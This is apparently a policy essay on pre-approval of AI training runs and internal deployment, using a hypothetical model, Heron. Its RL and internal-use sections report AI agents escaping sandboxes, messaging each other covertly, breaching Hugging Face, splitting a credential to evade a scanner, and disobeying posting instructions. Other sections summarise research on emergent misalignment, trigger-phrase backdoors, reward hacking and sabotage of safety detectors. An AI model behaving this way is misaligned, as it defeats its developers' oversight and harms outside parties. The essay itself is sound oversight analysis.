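A lower threshold would give earlier warning. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, argues that thresholds should assume other people will get more out of a model than its testers did. But a lab has to know how quickly it will use up the margin that a lower threshold creates, and Anthropic could not show that its tests gave the sixfold buffer it had promised. Approval before pretraining avoids part of this problem if it requires security to be ready before the run begins, because the slow security work is then finished before there is a model to steal.

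### What a two-week delay would cost

One argument against requiring approval is that a model can do little during pretraining, when it has no tools or users. A reviewer can let the run start and still stop Heron from acting in the world later, so an early refusal is essential only for dangers such as theft of the model. The reviewer would also have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, which are least reliable for new ones, and might refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

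Waiting for approval could also leave hardware idle. At the same cluster price, two idle weeks would cost between $29 million and $48 million, or 3% to 5% of a $1 billion training run. A bigger cluster would cost proportionally more. But the company could use the chips for other work, so it is unlikely to lose the full amount.

A late launch could cost far more than idle chips. If Heron would earn $5 billion in its first year (an invented figure), a two-week delay would cost about $190 million. But the company loses this only if the review holds up the launch. The company will spend months preparing a run of this size, and a reviewer can read most of the plan during that time.

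The rule for when approval is worthwhile gives some idea of how much the delay matters. Suppose the review costs $40 million and a dangerous model would do $20 billion of irreversible harm. Suppose also that the reviewer identifies 20% of dangerous models but stops 5% of safe ones, and that each safe model stopped costs $1 billion. On these invented figures, requiring approval is worthwhile if Heron has more than about a 2.2% chance of being dangerous.

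- If the review takes place during preparation and costs almost nothing, the figure falls to about 1.2%.
- If the review still costs $40 million but the reviewer notices half of the dangerous models, it falls to about 0.9%.

So in this example a better reviewer is worth more than a faster one.

The competitive effect of a delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic dropped its old pause rule because its rivals might not wait, but it still delayed a run nine months later.

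### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment with its developers' intentions. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

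*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves make the delay more convincing than a date change alone, because these people can't easily work on the next model at the same time.

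*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay slows AI progress by only two to three days. The figures differ because Anthropic may release its model six weeks late and lose sales to a rival while its researchers keep finding improvements that later models will use. If Lifland is roughly right, a delay like this does little to slow AI down, and its value depends almost entirely on whether the security and alignment work succeeds. His estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so the exact number of days shouldn't carry much weight.

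Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but one morning's trading, less than two weeks after the company went public, is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

The case shows that a leading company can wait before a large run. It is weaker evidence about sign-off, since Anthropic chose the delay and will decide for itself whether it has done enough. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. In Irving's version of a company pause, training would instead resume if other companies failed to follow. That condition suits a company trying to persuade its rivals, but one worried about theft should wait until its own security is good enough, whatever its rivals do.

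### What could a reviewer approve?

At this stage, a reviewer can't certify that Heron will be safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects reviewers to rely on unprincipled judgements and face heavy pressure to let progress continue, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He also lists the opposite risk, that reviewers could delay AI so long that an adversary builds powerful systems first or people miss out on AI's benefits.

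These are good reasons to ask the reviewer narrower questions. For Heron, the research team could submit a plan covering four matters:

- A capability forecast. The team gives a range for each important test and explains which pilots support it.
- Security readiness. Outside testers try to steal a dummy set of weights from the training cluster. If they succeed, the run waits until the company has fixed the weakness and they have tried again.
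- Evaluation points. Testers examine saved models at the points worked out earlier, when the run is 4%, 16% and 64% complete. The plan names the testers and says how soon they will report.
- Stopping conditions. The run pauses if a result falls outside its range or if someone gets at the weights. The plan also names who can restart it, so that the decision doesn't fall to whoever is on duty.

Security is probably the most useful of these, because the reviewer can check it before the run without knowing what Heron will be able to do, whereas the forecast may be wrong. The evaluation points and stopping conditions limit the damage from a wrong forecast, provided the testers report quickly. The first saved model is ready on about day 4. If the testers took three weeks to report on it, the run would by then be more than a quarter complete.

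### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has asked for government involvement in stages. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called in June for compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Researchers can learn more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two would be valuable.

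Amodei's November essay comes closest to requiring sign-off for pretraining. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says that companies should have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model. He also says that government should be able to block internal training runs that present an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that Amodei would block models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

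Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A waiting period restricts how a company uses a finished model and lets pretraining start on time, but it may slow progress more than the delayed run will. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and that waiting 14 days would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic did so throughout.

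The critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Lifland supports a government power to block training but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while risk assessment is so immature. He and Westover would rather start with rules that need less judgement, such as limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September essay because Amodei's self-interest conflicts with his moral concerns. He pointed out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for outside monitoring, are effective only because serious penalties back them up. The power to block training that Amodei proposed in November would partly answer Karpf's objection if Congress enacts it.

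### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

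OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is another way of expressing a model's loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, and measures it on its own private code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, which is a perplexity of about 2.7.

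In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for tracking AI progress by perplexity because he thinks most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. Perplexity is especially useful for approval before pretraining, because labs can forecast loss from small runs much better than they can forecast abilities. A reviewer could compare Heron's expected loss with the limit before the run starts.

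The published scores also support the worry about acting too late. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. If a limit were set 0.05 below the latest model's score, OpenAI would reach it in a little over two years at the old pace but in under four months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits it had little test data. Even so, a company that plans its safeguards around the old pace could reach the limit before they are ready.

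Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomes the measure but objects that it covers only pretraining and that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, despite OpenAI's great progress in post-training and reasoning during the almost three years between them. Under a perplexity limit, the two would have counted as nearly the same model.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 over 1,000 tokens, a total of 900. If another company's system splits the same text into 900 tokens and its model predicts the text equally well, its average is 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. But companies would also need to test on the same text, and OpenAI can't share its private code with rivals without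 the risk that they train on it.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a fair description of what OpenAI has published so far. Requiring proof of safeguards before a developer goes further would be real sign-off only if someone other than the developer could reject the proof.

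### Choosing a trigger

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply because a company knows months ahead how much it will use, and an auditor can check the records. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that limits on inputs such as computing power are fairly easy to game. They also ignore better methods, which let a lab get more from the same chips. A trigger based on predicted capability accounts for those methods, but the company proposing the run also makes the prediction. The third option is to review a run whenever it departs from an approved plan.

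The table applies the three triggers to some possible steps in Heron's development, assuming reviewers have already approved a plan for the full run.

| Step | More than 10^26 operations in the run | Forecast loss below an agreed limit | Departure from the approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run as planned, with 3 × 10^26 operations | Review | Review | No further review |
| New method gives the same result with 7.5 × 10^25 operations | No review | Review | Review |
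| One-day pilot starting from the company's best model | No review, unless earlier training counts | Depends on the starting model | Review, if the plan doesn't mention it |
| Halfway through, the team adds a large set of biology data | No further review | Probably no review, if the test text is computer code | Review |

No single trigger is enough. A departure rule only works once there is a plan, so a separate rule is needed to determine which runs require one. A sensible rule would require a plan if either the computing power or the forecast loss passed its limit, just as any one of four ratios could trigger a vote under the UK's old rule on acquisitions. Pilots that start from a powerful model would still need the quick check described above, since they may pass neither limit.

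The departure rule also needs to allow routine changes. Engineers often restart runs after hardware faults and adjust settings, and a reviewer who had to approve every adjustment would soon stop reading the requests. For example, the plan for Heron could allow up to 10% more computing power and any change to the learning rate, but require a new review for a new source of data, a move to a less secure cluster or a skipped evaluation.

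## Should reinforcement learning and fine-tuning runs need approval?

Unlike pretraining, RL lets a model act while it learns, so the model can do harm before the next checkpoint. In each round of a typical run, Heron makes thousands of attempts at its tasks inside a sandbox (a computing environment with no open connection to other systems), and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

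Even rare behaviour will probably turn up in a run of this size. If Heron makes 10,000 attempts in each of 1,000 rounds, something it does once in a million attempts will happen about 10 times. If breaking out of the sandbox earns a high score one of those times, training will make Heron more likely to try it again.

The model keeps changing during the run, so a reviewer can more usefully approve the things that should stay fixed, such as the sandbox, tools, monitoring and stopping conditions. OpenAI had trouble with most of these in 2026.

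### The July incident

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble started in May, when one training run included a task that needed files from the internet, which the sandbox blocked. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online anyway and failed. Over the next few weeks, agents in several runs began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

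In late June, agents broke into the shared service during a cybersecurity evaluation. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for the answers to their test, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the breach two days later.

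The breach took place during an evaluation, so a rule that covered only training runs would have missed it. But training may have contributed. The research model that did most of the damage had been trained in the weeks when agents could pass messages and get online. It may have learned then to look for ways to do so, though one case can't establish that.

Requiring approval before the May runs would probably not have helped, because the reviewer would have been told that the sandbox was secure and had no reason to doubt it. OpenAI had better opportunities to intervene later: when a team saw agents online in late May, when the alert came on 27 June, and when it restarted the evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

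According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had also raised more general concerns about security with OpenAI's top executives months before the incident. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

### A disputed threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Four days after the disclosure, several safety experts argued that the models behind the breach had already reached that level for cyberattacks (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*). Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. But he pointed out that the threshold requires a model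 to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the breach might not have involved the most severe. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached the Critical level, but said it was carrying out a thorough review.

In a similar dispute in February, critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model rated High for cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. The July models, by contrast, worked independently for days.

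In both cases, the company that wanted to continue also interpreted its own rule. A rule based on events, such as one that stops an RL run after any sandbox escape, would leave less room for argument and be easier to apply than one based on a capability level. Experts need weeks of testing to establish whether a model has reached Critical, but whether it has left its sandbox is usually a question of fact.

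On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Experts then confirmed these abilities in further tests, finding that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, calls Astra the first model to receive the Critical designation, so OpenAI had not given it to the research model behind the July breach.

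OpenAI paused activities on Astra that failed the new requirements and let others continue. This is looser than "halt further development" suggests, but it let the company run the model, which it needed to do to test whether its safeguards worked.

### Two pauses in two months

During its two-week pause in RL after the July incident, OpenAI strengthened its research environment, attacked it to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, after using smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, and kept some smaller experiments on hold.

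OpenAI published some of its evidence a few days later. It had built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the July breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary training. Finding no misbehaviour in, say, 100 tests would also be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. If even one in a thousand of Heron's 10 million attempts involved a task as tempting as these, a 3% rate would produce 300 attacks on the systems around it.

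OpenAI had to stop again on 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, because a research model had gained limited internet access. This pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's November account. The public learned of it more than a week after it began. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), which reported the announcement on 29 September, linked the pause to a growing number of reports of agents behaving unexpectedly and gaining access to sensitive areas.

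OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program), reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Finding these weaknesses in a deliberate test is much better than finding them in a training run, but the number found is a reason to doubt any plan that relies on the sandbox alone.

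OpenAI's management chose to make both pauses, so the pauses show that a leading lab can stop an RL run, but not that anyone else could have forced it to. OpenAI's announcement of the August restart did not name the people who approved it. The September incident also suggests that a reviewer could examine a month of serious security work, approve a restart in good faith and still be wrong about whether the model could escape.

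### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI has not given a total cost for its pauses, but it described "great cost and delays to frontier research" in its August statement. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could resume. A broad halt also delays safety research, which needs the same models and tools. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, a sensible order for any company in the same position.

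The monitoring uses computing power continuously. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI requires this for all RL runs and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, although this varies a lot between types of work. OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

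eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares this to setting aside a fifth of a computing cluster for monitoring, which overstates it. Inference is only part of an RL run, because the cluster also has to update the model. Suppose that Heron's run takes 60 days and that 60% of its computing goes on generating attempts. Monitoring would then add 12%, or about seven days of the cluster's time. That is half as much as two weeks of idleness, and it would protect every day of the run.

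Monitoring can also be fast enough to be useful. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Almost all of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

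The new rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The staff on call knew the activity was real but decided that an evaluation was a good enough explanation for it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false before continuing, which they couldn't have done because it wasn't false. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as NASA should have done before the Challenger launch.

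A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is only as reliable as that reasoning. Fortune (2026) cites research, including some from Anthropic, which found that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. But three former OpenAI safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are right, labs will be less able to rely on catching problems during a run, and approval beforehand will matter more.

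Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need such a pause, because its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. But eWeek notes that both Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models gained access to real organisations during evaluations.

### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for approving frontier RL runs. A Chinese financial journalist, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process in detail:

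1. Before starting or continuing a run, the training team writes a safety argument, which covers how the team will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
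4. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check whether the claims are true.
5. During the run, the work pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone finds a problem that undermines the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, the company has a plan ready for pausing all the runs it affects.

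The training team's argument has to address several of the problems from May. The team should use AI agents to find and repair faulty tasks, which might have caught the impossible one. It should also check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. 凤凰网 adds that the company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, because the model can still influence the next one after the company deletes it.

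The senior leaders responsible for a run are also responsible for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. That gives them a personal reason to care about safety, but also a reason to play down a problem after it happens. Regular outside access to the records would make problems harder to play down.

OpenAI has put some of these measures fully into practice, but not all.

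| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of RL runs and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | In force since August |
| Staff pause work unless they can show that a highest-priority alert is false | OpenAI has expected this since August |
| Frontier training without live internet access | In force by November |
| Written safety argument, dissenting report, individual vetoes, and automatic pause for unanswered alerts | OpenAI was introducing these in September |
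| Safety cases | Introduced by November; matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is a long-term aim |
| A framework that turns the guidelines into fixed rules | OpenAI was still writing it in September |

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complications that are hard to foresee. The description is honest, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether a particular run went through the whole process.

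The dissenting report is the best idea in the guidelines. NASA's reviewers failed partly because they all read the same reassuring documents, and a dissenting report gives the people with a veto a different account. The training team will usually know more than the dissenter, so the dissenter needs the raw records as well as the team's summary.

Dissenters also need to feel safe. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about security did so without success. In the autumn, the company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had helped lead its safety case programme. They deny breaking the company's rules and say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter gives only their side and does not establish that OpenAI punished them for disagreeing. But a company that asks staff to write dissenting reports should worry if they believe colleagues were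 punished for disagreeing, because frightened staff will soften their objections.

### Narrow training can change a model broadly

Fine-tuning on written examples gives a model no chance to act, so the danger lies in the model that comes out of it.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had chosen the eight questions because they were revealing, and the rate was lower on a wider set.

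They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users said they needed the code for a class on computer security. That model stayed well behaved. This is a problem for approving fine-tuning by inspecting the data, because a reviewer who looked only at the code would have had to approve both runs or reject both.

In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase would almost certainly have thought the model was safe.

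Later work suggests that the problem doesn't go away as models improve. When the research appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, it reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. This is consistent with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which found that larger models tend to be more affected.

RL can have the same effect, with the model itself producing the bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model on documents that described ways of cheating at programming tasks. They then ran RL on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training its scores got worse on every test of misalignment, although they had trained it only to pass programming tasks.

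The researchers then asked the model to help with the code for their own safety project, including a detector for cheating. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as normal ones. Because the researchers had planted the information about how to cheat, the experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens in an ordinary run, but much better evidence of what can follow if a model learns to cheat.

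After standard safety training, the model behaved well in conversations, which resembled that training, but often remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A lab that tests a fine-tuned model only by chatting with it could therefore miss the most dangerous behaviour.

Changing the instructions worked better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being bad in general. The result resembles the one with the computer security class, where the wording of the request also mattered more than the behaviour the model was copying.

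The damage can also be easy to repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. So a lab that notices the fault loses little, because it can retrain the model or go back to an earlier saved version. The serious risk is that the lab doesn't notice and uses the model to write code or train its successor.

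### Which runs should go to a reviewer?

These experiments don't support requiring approval for every fine-tuning run, because approval beforehand isn't a good way to catch this fault. Chen and colleagues' forecasting system, which inspects the data before a run, would raise more false alarms than correct ones. Testing the finished model is easier, and waiting for the results does no harm because the model has not acted during training.

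If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, asking it 14 questions has a 96% chance of producing at least one. If it does so 1% of the time, 300 questions have a 95% chance. A lab can run such a test automatically in minutes. However, a model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase, and otherwise less than 0.1% of the time, would pass 300 questions at least 74% of the time. The lab needs another safeguard against this, such as checking where the training data came from. These tests may also miss milder faults that users notice immediately, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

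The size of a run is a poor guide to whether it needs review. Betley and colleagues used only 6,000 examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with 10 examples, for less than $0.20. A threshold based on computing power would have exempted both runs from review. It is more useful to consider what the model can access during the run and what is new about the data or the grading.

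A lab could divide its runs into four tiers on that basis.

| Tier | Which runs | Before the run | During and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Fine-tuning a model weaker than those already on sale, without tools | The team records its plan | Ordinary tests |
| Test | Fine-tuning a strong model on data from familiar sources, without tools | A colleague looks over the data | Automated tests, including agent tasks, before anyone else uses the model |
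| Quick check | New sources of data, examples of harmful behaviour, weaker safety training, or RL without tools | One reviewer outside the team answers within a day | The same tests, with extra ones for the specific risk |
| Full sign-off | RL or risky evaluations with tools on a frontier model, new kinds of access, or a restart after an escape | Safety argument, dissenting report, and leaders who can each refuse | Constant monitoring, automatic pauses and further reviews |

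The bottom two tiers would contain most of the runs. Suppose a lab does 1,000 post-training runs a year, of which 10 need full sign-off, 90 need a quick check and 900 need neither. If a full review takes 100 hours of staff time, reviewing every run would take 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 60 people. If a quick check takes four hours, the tiered rule would take 1,360 hours, which is less than a year's work for one person. The lab could use some of the time saved to review the 10 most important runs more thoroughly.

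OpenAI already does something similar, although it sorts work mainly by the model's abilities. Its rules are strictest for Astra and for models specialised in cybersecurity. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". This is a good start, but it isn't enough for fine-tuning, because a few thousand examples can determine whether the same model is harmless or dangerous.

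A team could get around the rule by splitting a risky change into several small runs that each look unimportant. The lab can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one a reviewer examined, not just with the one before it. If the total change since that review would have needed a check in a single run, the next run needs one.

Teams will also put some runs in the wrong tier, by mistake or to save time. An auditor could check a random one in ten of the lower-tier runs to see whether they were classified correctly. If a team misclassified 10 runs in a year, the auditor would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. That should make most teams careful, provided a wrong classification has consequences.

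For the top tier, one approval at the start isn't enough. Forecasts of RL results are most reliable up to about twice the computing power used to make them, so a reviewer could look again each time the run doubles. If Heron's plan relies on a pilot one-sixteenth the size of the full run, the pilot's forecast covers the first eighth, and reviews at one-eighth, a quarter and half of the planned computing would cover the rest. Testers could start on a saved model a few days before each review so that the cluster doesn't sit idle.

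Restarting a run after a model has escaped its sandbox belongs in the top tier, because a reviewer is most likely to know something useful once the sandbox has failed. The reviewer can ask how the model got out, whether other routes remain and who has tried to find them. On 7 July, OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages between agents meant. Refusing to allow the restart until somebody had explained those messages would have delayed the evaluations by days and might have prevented the breach.

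## Should a lab's own use of a new model need approval?

Some of the most capable models never face a pre-release check because their developers keep them for internal use. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, the strongest model in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use the model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. If internal deployment doesn't need approval, a model like this can do months of important work without being approved.

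Internal users also have access that customers never get. When the hypothetical model Heron leaves its sandbox, an engineer might run it with her own permissions, so it could start jobs on the training cluster and perhaps reach the weights of other models. METR points out that testing a product before sale suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But Heron could damage its developer, or the next model, before it had any customers.

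### Apollo Research's case

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that governance of internal deployment appeared to be missing altogether. It worried most that a misaligned model used for AI research might shape its successors until people lost control of the process, and that a few people might use advanced AI inside a company to gain great power without outsiders noticing. Its recommendations include an oversight board for internal deployment.

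A board of company staff could help with a misaligned model, since nobody at the company benefits from one, but it would do little to prevent a power grab by the people who appointed it. To prevent one, outsiders need to know at least which models a company uses and for what purposes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes regular, detailed reports as one of the few ways to find such risks in time. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, though they don't need anyone's permission to use them.

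Apollo meant its scenarios as illustrations, and neither has happened in full. But Model 2 now generates training data, so a fault in it could pass directly into later models.

### Finding faults by using the model

The main argument against a long wait is that staff find faults that tests miss. OpenAI has good evidence of this from its long-running model. In an internal evaluation, the company gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on Slack. The challenge's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it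 where the scanner couldn't recognise it.

After pausing access, OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones and missed only minor actions. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

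Tests designed for shorter tasks might never have given the model an hour to look for a way out. But OpenAI learned about the weakness only because the model had used it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, yet other entrants had seen the method, and six later records cite it. That leak was harmless, but a leak of the model's weights would have been just as hard to reverse. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems about a week before it published its account on 20 July, so it had not yet solved the wider problem.

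This evidence supports a small, closely monitored trial before general use. Such a trial is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If 50 people run 3,000 sessions with Heron and none goes seriously wrong, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as one in 1,000. If the whole company then runs 100,000 sessions a week, that rate would mean 100 serious failures a week. A reviewer should therefore widen access in several steps, and the trial should include the long tasks that staff want to give the model.

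Delaying internal use is fairly cheap, as long as it doesn't also delay the release. Suppose Heron would make 1,000 staff 10% more productive, and each costs the company $10,000 a week. A week's delay would then lose $1 million of work, or $10 million if Heron would double their output. Suppose the review takes one week, catches half of all dangerous models, and prevents $20 billion of irreversible harm each time it catches one. Even at the higher cost, the review is worthwhile if Heron has more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. This estimate leaves out safe models that the reviewer stops by mistake, but at this stage a mistake usually means a few more weeks of testing rather than the loss of the model.

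### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Anthropic devotes about one page of its 186-page Risk Report to the review it holds before internal deployment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says this review consists mostly of discussions among "key stakeholders". It relies mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier saved models and, for practical reasons, has a "much shorter duration" than a full review. While evidence on Model 2 was still incomplete, Anthropic limited its use to settings with better controls.

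"Key stakeholders" could mean people who can each refuse approval or people who only attend a meeting. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, which probably include the decision to use a new model internally.

thezvi welcomes the review but argues that the main one should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since that may be where the biggest danger lies. This is persuasive, particularly for a model that will never have a release review. The reliance on older saved models is harder to fix, because the finished model is new and testing takes time. On the invented figures above, though, holding Heron back for two weeks of tests would cost between $2 million and $20 million. A company that had spent $1 billion training it could afford that.

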